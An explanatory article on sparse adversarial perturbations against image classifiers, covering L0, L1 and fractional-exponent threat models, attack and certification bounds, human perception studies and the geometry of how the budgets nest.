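# Sparse adversarial perturbations: L0 and L1 threat models and the case for fractional norms

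## Adversarial perturbations and how their size is measured

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, even though a person would judge it as before. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. The change the attacker adds to the picture is called the perturbation, written δ. A sparse perturbation changes only a few parts of the picture, often by a lot, while a dense one changes nearly all of it, usually by very little.

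Attacks of this kind are older than modern neural networks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace them back to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct them for neural networks, and one of the groups, led by Christian Szegedy, coined the name. The best-known example is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), where an invisibly faint pattern added to a photograph changed the label given by the classifier GoogLeNet, from "panda" to "gibbon" in the version that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces. That pattern was dense, with entries all of the same tiny size. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, instead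 changed a photograph's label by altering 0.04% of its pixels, though the altered pixels are easy to see.

### What a threat model fixes

No classifier can withstand an attacker with no limits, who could replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon. Researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of which perturbations the attacker may use and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). For images, the attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a distance measure and a budget, which is the largest perturbation allowed under that measure.

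Nobody can test a claim of robustness without such a statement. Suppose a defence is said to be robust to perturbations up to a certain size under one distance, and an attacker defeats it with perturbations that are small under another. Carlini and colleagues count that attack as useful research but not as a break of the defence, because the defence was never said to stop it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, likewise warns against comparing success rates directly across threat models.

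The main division by attacker knowledge is between white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients, which measure how the model's error would change with a slight change to each pixel value. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and see the model's output. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish score-based attacks, where the model returns a confidence for every label, from decision-based attacks, where it returns only the top label. An attacker can also build a substitute model, attack that with full knowledge, and hope that the result transfers to the real target. Grey-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its weights.

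Black-box access is closer to what an outsider has, but white-box attacks are the most common choice for evaluating defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that this is because full knowledge permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement. Carlini and colleagues add Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a designer should assume the attacker knows how the defence works.

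### Two ways to pose the attack

Write x for the original picture, y for its correct label and D for the chosen distance. A fixed-budget attack looks for the most damaging perturbation of size at most ε:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\delta)\le\varepsilon .$$

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) formulate the attack as maximizing the loss within the budget and then checking whether the predicted label has changed.

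A minimum-distance attack instead asks for the smallest perturbation that works:

$$\min_{\delta}\; D(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq y ,$$

where f is the label that the model assigns. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, use this version, with the number of changed values as D. The outcome for each picture is a distance, and researchers often report the median over a test set.

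The fixed-budget and minimum-distance problems are closely related. Given the minimum distance for every test picture, the accuracy at any budget ε is the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly and whose minimum distance exceeds ε. Matyasko and Chau (2021) point out in *PDPGD* that a fixed-budget attack must therefore be rerun for each budget, while one run of a minimum-distance attack covers them all. However, the minimum-distance problem is harder to solve. The label either changes or it doesn't, so the condition f(x+δ) ≠ y provides no useful gradient, and attackers have to replace it with a smoother quantity.

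### Four distances

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, called coordinates. A greyscale image has one brightness value per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. The perturbation δ has one entry for each coordinate.

The literature mostly uses four distances. The L0 count is the number of nonzero entries of δ. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity distance is the largest absolute change. For a picture of four grey pixels and the perturbation δ = (0.4, 0, −0.2, 0.4), the L0 count is 3 and the L1 distance is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1. The L2 distance is the square root of 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.16, which is 0.6, and the L-infinity distance is 0.4.

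It helps to set this beside two other perturbations with the same total change, one that puts everything on a single pixel and one that spreads it evenly:

| Distance | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0, −0.2, 0.4) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The single bright pixel is the smallest of the three perturbations under L0 and the largest under L2 and L-infinity. All three have the same L1 norm. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.25 can use the even spread but not the single bright pixel, and an attacker with an L0 budget of 1 can use the pixel but not the even spread.

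None of these numbers accurately measures what people see, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) already cautioned. Carlini and colleagues go further and call such budgets "highly limited" as a picture of real threats. They still defend the budgets because they are precise and because a model that fails within one will almost certainly also fail against a more realistic attacker.

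### Exponents below one

L1 and L2 are two cases of a single formula,

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

with p = 1 and p = 2. As p grows without limit the result approaches the L-infinity distance. The formula also gives a number when p lies between 0 and 1, and that number is a fractional distance. Take p = 1/2 and the perturbation (0.4, 0, −0.2, 0.4) again. The square roots of the absolute entries are about 0.632, 0, 0.447 and 0.632. They add up to 1.71, and squaring the total gives 2.93. The same calculation gives 1 for the single bright pixel and 4 for the even spread, so the three perturbations fall in the same order as under L0, which is the main attraction of small exponents.

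When p is below one, the formula violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can never be shorter than the direct route (‖a + b‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + ‖b‖). At p = 1/2, the perturbations (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length (√1 + √0)² = 1, but their sum, (1, 1), has length (√1 + √1)² = 4, which is more than 1 + 1 = 2. For this reason mathematicians call the formula a quasi-norm rather than a norm.

Leaving off the outer exponent repairs the damage. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, work with the p-th-power sum,

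$$\sum_i|\delta_i|^p ,$$

which gives 1 for (1, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and 2 for (1, 1), so the inequality holds, here with nothing to spare. It holds in general too. Take two positive numbers a and b with total s. The fractions a/s and b/s both lie between 0 and 1, and raising such a fraction to a power below one never makes it smaller. Hence (a/s)^p + (b/s)^p is at least a/s + b/s = 1, and multiplying through by s^p gives a^p + b^p ≥ (a + b)^p. Adding this up over the coordinates proves the inequality for whole perturbations, since changes of opposite sign only make their sum smaller. The p-th-power sum is therefore a true metric for every p up to 1.

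The sum is still not a norm, because doubling a perturbation multiplies it by 2^p rather than 2. The L0 count is a more extreme case, because doubling a perturbation does not change it.

Limiting the p-th-power sum to b restricts the attacker in exactly the same way as limiting the fractional distance to b^(1/p). The two numbers can be very different, since a limit of 3 on the sum corresponds to a distance of 9 at p = 1/2 and 59,049 at p = 1/10. The sum is much easier to interpret. Changing one coordinate from 0 to 1 adds exactly 1 to it whatever the exponent, so a limit of 3 always allows three such changes.

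### The image box, pixels and colour channels

A perturbed picture must still be a valid picture, so every value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1. This constraint, called the image box, applies alongside the distance budget in both versions of the attack problem. If the last pixel of the four-pixel picture starts at 0.8, adding 0.4 would raise it to 1.2, which is brighter than white. The attacker can raise it only to 1, so that entry of δ shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2.

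The box constraint matters most under L0. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *Sparse-RS* that an L0 budget does not limit how much each chosen pixel may change, so the box is the only limit on the size of the change.

The usual test sets are three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains grey-scale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers commonly resize to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all. The same L0 budget of 24 pixels covers about 3% of an MNIST image, 2.3% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.05% of a resized ImageNet image.

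L0 size is also ambiguous for colour pictures, which makes published figures easy to misread. Croce and Hein count a pixel once if any of its three colour channels changes, and Matyasko and Chau do the same in one version of their attack. Cinà and colleagues count every channel value separately, so a CIFAR-10 picture has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 values that can change, rather than 1,024 pixels. Turning a black pixel pure red counts as one change under either convention, but turning it white counts as one changed pixel or three changed channel values. The two L0 figures for the same perturbation can therefore differ by up to a factor of three.

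A perturbation of k channel values changes at most k pixels, and a perturbation of k pixels changes at most 3k channel values. An attacker with k pixels is therefore at least as strong as one with k channel values, and no stronger than one with 3k. The difference can be large in practice. Croce and colleagues ran the same search under both conventions against a CIFAR-10 model trained to withstand L1 perturbations. The model's error rate reached 81.0% when the search could change 24 pixels, but only 38.3% when it could change 24 channel values. They describe the two conventions as separate threat models that are "not directly comparable".

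### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

A model's true robustness is the share of test pictures that it classifies correctly and that no perturbation within the budget can make it misclassify. Trying every perturbation is infeasible, because there are more than 10^48 ways to choose 24 pixels from a CIFAR-10 picture, even before choosing their colours. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that an exact check is also computationally intractable in general for L-infinity budgets. Researchers run an attack instead.

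A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled on that picture, and anyone can check this by running the model on the altered version. If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack, is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and stronger attacks lower that bound.

Croce and colleagues attacked a standard network, allowing 50 changed pixels per ImageNet photograph. The better of two white-box attacks reduced its robust accuracy to 13.0%, while a black-box search that saw only the model's scores reduced it to 1.8%. The white-box attacks missed many perturbations despite having full access to the model. This is a particular danger under L0, because gradients are a poor guide to which pixels to change. Defences have repeatedly looked strong because the attacks used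 to test them missed perturbations in this way. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which researchers circumvented 13 published defences by tailoring their attacks to each.

For some models, it is possible to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a given picture. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof succeeds. No attack within the budget can push accuracy on the test pictures below this figure. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) contrasts this guarantee with tests against a fixed set of attacks. Proof methods can fail on a picture that is safe, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under the worst attack within the budget.

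*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports both bounds for one CIFAR-10 model under L2 budgets. The model classifies 81.1% of unaltered images correctly. At a budget of 36/255 (about 0.14), its true robustness lies between 69.9% and 76.1%. At 72/255 the range is 55.3% to 69.7%, and at 108/255 it is 40.4% to 62.6%. The gap between the bounds grows from about 6 to 22 percentage points as the budget triples, but these figures don't show whether the attack is too weak or the proof too loose.

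The smallest adversarial perturbation is no larger than any that an attack finds and no smaller than the radius that a proof guarantees. Each bound is specific to the distance measure used to compute it. For example, turning one black pixel of a colour picture white is an L2 change of √3, or about 1.73. That is four times the largest budget that Lai and colleagues tested, so their L2 guarantees do not cover this change.

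## Where sparse changes matter in practice, and what people notice

Sparse budgets are useful in practice if some real attackers can change only a few parts of an input. Physical attacks are the best-known example. Someone who wants a camera to misread a road sign can't adjust every pixel of the photograph, but can put a sticker on the sign. He, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *DorPatch*, therefore regard attacks that perturb a whole image as impractical for real objects. The earliest physical attack they list used specially designed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face-recognition system or impersonate someone else. A later one, RP2, used graffiti-like stickers to fool a model that reads traffic signs.

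Researchers usually model such attacks as patches. *ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lets the attacker choose one square region anywhere in the image, typically 1% to 5% of its area, and give each pixel inside it any valid value. An L0 budget also leaves most pixels unchanged and allows any valid value for the rest, but the attacker can scatter the changed pixels instead of keeping them adjacent. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 729 positions for a two-by-two square, but about 15.6 billion sets of four pixels. For five pixels, *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of sets at about 2.4 trillion. A proof that no four changed pixels can fool a model also covers every two-by-two patch, but a proof for patches does not cover scattered pixels.

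The usual budgets also differ in size. A patch covering 1% of a resized ImageNet photograph contains about 500 pixels, ten times the budget of the 50-pixel attacks by Croce and colleagues. A pixel count is an awkward measure for a physical object, because a sticker seen from twice the distance covers about a quarter as many pixels.

Some defences depend on the patch being in one piece. PatchCleanser slides a mask large enough to cover the whole patch across the image and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. He et al. defeated it by spreading the patch over several separate areas, and PatchCleanser even certified some of the resulting wrong labels. RP2's scattered stickers did not achieve this, because masking part of the pattern spoiled its effect. Each piece of the new patch still had a minimum area, so that an attacker could print it and stick it on. This attack is less constrained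 than a single patch but more constrained than a free choice of pixels.

### Tables, malware and spam

In tabular data, each coordinate is a field with its own unit. A record of network traffic might hold a duration in seconds, a number of bytes and the name of a protocol. An L1 distance between two such records adds seconds to bytes, so it depends on how the designer scaled the columns. Counting changed fields avoids that problem, and it fits a threat model in which the attacker controls, say, two fields out of forty.

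The count still treats every field as equally easy to change and independent of the rest, but in network traffic the packet rate follows from the number of packets and the duration. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes Lp budgets outside images as a stand-in for "some arbitrary limitation on adversarial capabilities". For NSL-KDD, a benchmark of network connections for testing intrusion detectors, the paper also requires altered records to keep to behaviour already observed for their class, such as a typical packet rate. The evidence comes from a benchmark experiment rather than a recorded attack by someone who controlled a few fields.

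Malware detectors can work from a list of yes-or-no features of a program, such as whether it contains a certain instruction. Switching a feature always changes its value by exactly 1. The L0 count, the L1 distance and the p-th-power sum are therefore equal for every exponent p, so choosing between them makes no difference.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) cite at least two defences against attackers who change a limited number of malware features. They find it implausible that malware authors would restrict themselves this way. A malware author can rewrite any part of the program as long as it still does its harm, and sophisticated authors already encrypt the harmful part and randomise the code that decrypts it.

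They are less critical of work on spam filters, and credit one study with a realistic justification for an L0 limit. They also praise a filter built to counter a trick that spammers really used, misspelling words that filters associate with spam. Spammers have a reason to alter few words because the message has to stay readable.

A count of changed coordinates fits the misspelled message best of these cases. It also works for tables if the fields are about equally hard to change. For patches, it rightly sets no limit on how much each pixel can change, but it ignores the patch's shape.

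### What people notice

Another argument for small L0 budgets is that a picture with nearly all its pixels intact should look unchanged. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) tested this on paper ballots in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*. They trained four models to tell filled voting bubbles from blank ones in greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels. Their imagined attacker controls a ballot printer and adds marks meant to escape voters' notice. Six election-security experts reviewed printed examples of six attacks and decided by majority vote which attack strengths were imperceptible.

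The experts accepted changes of up to 16/255 on every pixel, but when the attacker could change pixels freely, they accepted only one changed pixel. The next L0 budget tested was ten pixels, so the true limit could be a little higher than one. A change of 16/255 on each of 2,000 pixels adds up to an L1 distance of about 125, compared with at most 1 for the single pixel. The limit for the L1 attack was 20.

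At these strengths, the one-pixel attack caused no errors on printed and scanned ballots. The L1 attack reduced one model's accuracy to 50.1% and another's to 70.8%. Kamal and colleagues rank it as the most effective attack on three of the four models, but the third of these still had an accuracy of 97.1%, barely below the 97.6% for unaltered ballots.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues measured visibility more systematically in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019). Participants viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels. They strengthened each of ten kinds of change to each photograph step by step until they could just notice it. The changes ranged from altering a single colour value to altering the whole image, and two came from real attack methods. The researchers recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed every attention check.

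In the panda image, a change to 96 scattered pixels became noticeable at a median of 31 brightness levels out of 255, a total change of 8,928 levels. A dense attack pattern became noticeable only at a total of about 1.07 million levels, or roughly four per colour value. People tolerated about 120 times as much total change when it was spread out. Still, many participants who changed only a single red value gave up without seeing a difference, even after shifting it by 128 levels.

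The same experiment rules out a match between perception and any Lp distance. If s colour values all change by the same amount a, the distance is

$$\|\delta\|_p = a\,s^{1/p}.$$

Two changes with the same s should then become noticeable at the same a, whatever the exponent. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph. The median participant noticed the changes at 62 levels when they were scattered, but at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. Colour mattered too. On the panda, changing only the red channel of 288 scattered pixels took 57.5 levels to notice, while changing all three channels of 96 pixels took 31. Both change 288 channel values, but the one that touches fewer pixels was easier to see.

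Among the measures in the study, p = 3 was the best approximation, although much variation remained. The two panda medians above help to explain why. Their L3 distances are similar, at about 205 for the scattered pixels and 258 for the dense pattern, whereas their L1 distances differ by a factor of 120 and their distances at p = 1/2 by a factor of over 100,000. Three photographs are a small sample, but the results do not support choosing an exponent below one on the grounds that it matches human vision.

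Dense changes also become visible once they are strong enough. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. Participants mostly missed L-infinity changes of 1/255 and 2/255. Most answers were correct at 4/255, and over 80% were correct at 8/255. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), however, 26 volunteers did no better than chance at 4/255, even though they saw each altered face next to the original.

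The pattern of the change explains part of such differences. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants each looked at 40 images from four attacks, all with an L-infinity budget of 16 brightness levels, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. Because everyone had to pick half, these figures rank the attacks by how altered their images seemed, but do not measure how often people would notice the changes unprompted.

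Changes confined to a patch also vary in how noticeable they are. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a machine-learning background compared clean and patched images side by side. They detected 94.5% of the patches from one method and 4.2% of those from another designed to make patches hard to see. Placement is one likely reason, since *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that changes stand out more on flat areas than on textured ones.

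Very little of this recent work compares sparse and dense changes of equal size. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, come closest. They capped the change to any one colour value, which forced L1 attacks to spread their changes over more values. In selected ImageNet tests, this lowered two estimates of visual difference, but those estimates came from neural networks rather than human viewers.

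### When a small change alters the content

People may still recognize what a picture shows even when they can see that it has been changed. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a small Lp distance guarantees that they will. They asked 399 people to label 25 images each. Separate groups saw unaltered images, images altered to fool a model, and images altered by a similar amount to fool both the model and people. The table gives the share of correct human answers.

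| Distance and test set | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the model | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4.9% of pixels (model), 4.5% (people too), on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 row has by far the widest gap. Changing about 35 well-chosen pixels was enough to make people read a different digit, and they were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as others were in their right ones. The rows don't allow a fair comparison between distances, because a member of the team edited the digits by hand with photo software, while an algorithm made the CIFAR-10 images. Participants labelled the digits without seeing the originals, so the 97% measures whether they could still read the digits, not whether they noticed the changed pixels.

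Goodfellow (2018) shows in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that an MNIST 3 and an MNIST 7 can differ in only 63 pixels. An attacker with a budget of 63 pixels can therefore turn one genuine digit into another, and a model that kept the original label would be wrong. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a lower budget might prevent such changes, but add that it might also exclude successful attacks.

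### Whether real attackers keep to a budget

Gilmer and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would stand even if some Lp distance matched human vision perfectly. They argue that real attackers seldom need to stay close to a particular starting image. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the video or film it off a screen, because viewers will put up with obvious changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where indistinguishable changes were an attacker's only sensible option, and found none.

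They also tried less restricted attacks on an MNIST model trained to withstand L-infinity changes of 0.3. Its accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker could freely alter the background around each digit. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, with a median of six attempts per error.

The ballot attack is a better example of when visibility matters, since a voter might notice stray marks. But the attack remains hypothetical, and Kamal and colleagues did not target any model used in US elections. The voter also never sees the unaltered ballot, so the marks only have to avoid looking suspicious.

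Carlini and colleagues give the main reply, which is that such budgets are precise. Two teams that both allow 24 changed pixels can compare their attacks, and Deng and colleagues can try to prove a model robust to five changed pixels because the set of permitted images has an exact definition. Gilmer and colleagues concede that quantifiable rules have helped follow-up research, and say that early researchers intended Lp budgets as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to other problems. They think it has not, because the best solutions optimise the chosen distance directly and do not seem to generalise to other threat models.

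The reply justifies using Lp budgets to measure progress, but not calling a model secure because it does well under one. Researchers have often called models secure on this basis without much argument. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used Lp distances for their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the distances matched human perception. An L0 result supports a security claim only if there is a separate reason why the attacker can change only a few coordinates, as there is for the spammer whose message must stay readable.

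## The case for exponents below one: what the geometry shows

The reasons for studying fractional budgets are theoretical. They have no practical example like the spammer who can alter only a few words, which motivates L0 budgets, and Levine and Feizi noted in 2022 that attacks within fractional budgets had yet to emerge in practice.

One reason to study exponents below one is to have defences ready before the attacks appear. *A Hybrid First-Order Method for Nonconvex ℓₚ-Ball Constrained Optimization* (Wang, Yang and Deng, 2021) presented a way to optimise within a fractional-norm budget and listed adversarial examples among its possible uses. Levine and Feizi took this as a sign that defences were worth developing. The argument is weak on its own because it applies to any distance that someone learns to optimise.

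Wang and colleagues mainly wanted a method that works for exponents between 0 and 1, since most research on sparse optimisation deals with p = 0 or p = 1. They tested it on signal recovery and on a standard geometric subproblem, but not on image classifiers.

Levine and Feizi's other argument, which concerns attackers more directly, is that fractional budgets are "soft" versions of an L0 budget. The attacker can still change some pixels completely, but can also change others slightly and use less of the budget on each, whereas an L0 budget counts any change to a pixel in full. They suggest that this may matter for physical attacks. A sticker with a blurred edge is one plausible case, since it slightly alters the pixels around it and an L0 budget would count each of them in full.

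### What a budget buys

Changing one coordinate by an amount a adds a^p to the p-th-power sum, and the attacker must keep that sum within a budget. The table shows how many coordinates an attacker with a budget of 10 can change by a given amount each. The smallest amount, 1/255, is one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

| Change to each coordinate | L0 | p = 1/3 | p = 1/2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
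| 1/255 | 10 | 63 | 159 | 2,550 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 21 | 31 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At p = 1/2, a small change to a pixel counts for less than a full change, but not proportionally less. A change of 0.1 adds 0.32 to the sum of |δ|^p, about a third of what a full change adds. Raising a black pixel from 0 to 0.1 therefore adds 0.32, while raising the same pixel from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.05. An attacker who has already changed a pixel has reason to change it a lot.

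Exponents below one penalize spreading a change across coordinates. Suppose the attacker wants a total change of 1. If the whole change is on one coordinate, the sum of |δᵢ|^p is 1 for every exponent p. If it is divided equally among 100 coordinates, the sum is still 1 under L1, but 10 at p = 1/2 and 100 under L0.

The "soft L0" argument gives no reason to prefer a particular p, or even the power formula. Levine and Feizi's method works with any penalty that starts at zero, rises with the size of the change, and never adds more for an extra bit of change than for the bit before it. The penalty can also differ between coordinates. Someone who knew which changes a real attacker found hard could build that into the penalty directly. When nobody knows this, p = 1/2 is a convenient choice.

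### The analogy with signal recovery

The best experimental support for exponents below one comes from another field, sparse signal recovery. There, an engineer reconstructs an unknown signal from a few measurements, knowing only that most of its entries are zero. Many signals fit the measurements, and the obvious choice is the one with the fewest nonzero entries. Finding it is computationally intractable in general, so engineers often look for the signal with the smallest L1 norm, which is much easier to find.

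Minimizing the L1 norm can miss the sparsest signal that fits the measurements. Suppose a signal has three entries, and the measurements show that x₁ = x₂ and 3x₁ + x₃ = 1. Both (0, 0, 1) and (1/3, 1/3, 0) fit. The first is sparser, but its L1 norm is 1 and the second's is only 2/3, so L1 minimization selects the second. At p = 1/2, the sums of the entries' p-th powers are 1 for the first and about 1.15 for the second, so minimizing that sum selects the sparser signal. The sparser signal has the smaller sum whenever p is below about 0.63.

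Chartrand (2007), in *Exact reconstruction of sparse signals via nonconvex minimization*, found the same effect at a larger scale. The signals had 512 entries, and the measurements were randomly selected Fourier coefficients of each signal. In one trial with 16 nonzero entries and 48 measurements, the L1 search returned a signal that was wrong by 41%. Its L1 norm was 22.7, below the true signal's 23.4, so the error came from minimizing the L1 norm, not from a failure of the search. Minimizing with p = 1/2 recovered the signal exactly from the same measurements.

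Over the whole experiment, p = 1/2 could recover signals with nearly twice as many nonzero entries as L1 could from the same number of measurements. Even p = 0.95 needed 12% fewer measurements than L1 for signals with 16 nonzero entries. The gains shrank as p fell further. Chartrand also proved a condition under which the true signal has the smallest p-th-power sum, but the searches were not guaranteed to find that minimum.

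Later work is less one-sided. Zheng, Maleki and colleagues (2015), in *Does ℓₚ-minimization outperform ℓ₁-minimization?*, confirmed that without noise, exponents below one can recover signals that are much less sparse than those L1 can recover. However, the limit on how dense the signal can be is the same for every exponent below one, including 0, so the only advantage of a fractional exponent over p = 0 in that setting is that it may be easier to compute. p = 0 did best with very little noise, and L1 did best with a great deal of it. Saab, Chartrand and Yılmaz, in *Stable Sparse Approximations via Nonconvex Optimization*, likewise found that whether some p below one gives better guarantees than L1 depends on the noise and the measurements.

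L1 can also outperform smaller exponents without noise. *On the Performance of Sparse Recovery via ℓₚ-minimization (0≤p≤1)* (2010) considers the easier task of recovering only signals whose nonzero entries have fixed positions and signs. The recovery threshold, where higher is better, is 1 for L1 but 2/3 for every smaller exponent. The paper also gives explicit cases where an exponent below one returns a signal with more nonzero entries than L1 does.

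An attacker looking for a sparse perturbation has a similar problem, except that the perturbation must make the classifier err, whereas the signal had to fit the measurements. The analogy is imperfect because neural networks are nonlinear and any perturbation that works will do, so there is no true one to recover. It still suggests that minimising a p-th-power sum may be a good way to find attacks that change few pixels. Small exponents would then be a useful search tool even if every real attacker had an L0 budget.

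### How the budgets nest

Inside the image box, no entry of δ can be larger than 1 in absolute value. For any number t between 0 and 1 and any exponent p between 0 and 1,

$$t\;\le\;t^p\;\le\;1 .$$

Coordinates that the attacker leaves alone cost nothing under any of the budgets. Applying the inequality to each changed coordinate and adding up gives

$$\sum_i|\delta_i|\;\le\;\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\;\le\;\|\delta\|_0 ,$$

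where the last term is the L0 count. If the count is at most k, the p-th-power sum is at most k as well, and if the sum is at most k, so is the L1 distance. The L0 set with budget k therefore lies within the p-th-power set with budget k, which lies within the L1 set with budget k. Two fractional exponents nest in the same way, with the smaller exponent giving the smaller set.

A proof that no perturbation in the L1 set fools a model therefore also covers all the smaller sets. An attack that succeeds by changing k coordinates also counts as a success at every larger exponent. For a fixed k, a model's true robustness cannot increase as p rises from 0 to 1. Measured robust accuracy might still increase if the attack used at the larger exponent is worse at finding perturbations.

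The nesting depends on the image box. Without it, a coordinate could change by 4, which counts as 4 under L1 but only 2 at p = 1/2. The nesting also depends on the unit of the budget, since a fractional distance of 10 at p = 1/2 allows only three full changes and does not cover an L0 budget of 10. Finally, the L0 budget must count coordinates rather than pixels, because covering k changed colour pixels takes an L1 budget of 3k.

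### The convex hull of an L0 budget

The nesting does not determine how much an attacker gains by moving from one set to the next. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) provides part of the answer.

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. L0 sets are not convex. With two black pixels and a budget of one change, an attacker can turn either pixel white but cannot turn both mid-grey, even though that image lies midway between the two permitted ones. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, so it includes all such averages.

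Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe this hull exactly. They measure each change as a share of the room that the pixel has in that direction. A pixel at 0.8 can rise by 0.2 or fall by 0.8, so raising it by 0.1 uses half of its room and lowering it by 0.1 uses an eighth. Write s_i for the share that pixel i uses. For greyscale images and a whole number k, the theorem states that

$$\text{hull of the L0 set with budget } k\;=\;\text{image box}\;\cap\;\Big\{\textstyle\sum_i s_i\le k\Big\}.$$

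Each changed pixel uses a share of its room that is at most 1, so the shares of k changed pixels add up to at most k. The L0 set therefore lies inside the set on the right. That set is convex, so it also contains the L0 set's convex hull, which is half of the proof.

For the other half, we need only check the corners of the set on the right, because a closed and bounded convex set is the hull of its corners. A corner is a point that does not lie midway between two other points of the set. If two pixels both use a share strictly between 0 and 1, shifting a little of the share from one to the other, in either direction, keeps the total the same, so the point lies midway between two others and is not a corner. If only one pixel uses such a share, the total is not a whole number and must be below k, so that pixel's share can change slightly either way and the point is again not a corner. At a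 corner, then, every pixel uses none or all of its room, and at most k pixels use any. Every corner therefore belongs to the L0 set, so the hull of the L0 set contains the whole set on the right.

For colour images with an L0 budget in pixels, a similar theorem holds if each pixel counts only the largest share among its three channels. Turning a black pixel white then uses 1 unit, compared with 3 under a plain L1 budget on channel values.

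### Black and white pixels make the exponent irrelevant to linear models

If every pixel of the original picture is 0 or 1, each can change in only one direction, by at most 1. The share s_i is then the size of the change, and the sum of the shares is the L1 distance. So the hull of the L0 set with budget k equals the L1 set with budget k inside the image box. Every fractional set lies between the two, so it has the same hull.

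A linear classifier scores each label with a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and picks the label with the highest score. The correct label's lead over any rival is then also a weighted sum plus a constant. The lead at an average of several perturbations is the average of their leads, which is no lower than the lowest of them, so allowing the attacker to use averages doesn't make the worst case any worse. For black and white pixels and a whole number k, a linear classifier therefore has the same worst case under L0, L1 and every exponent in between.

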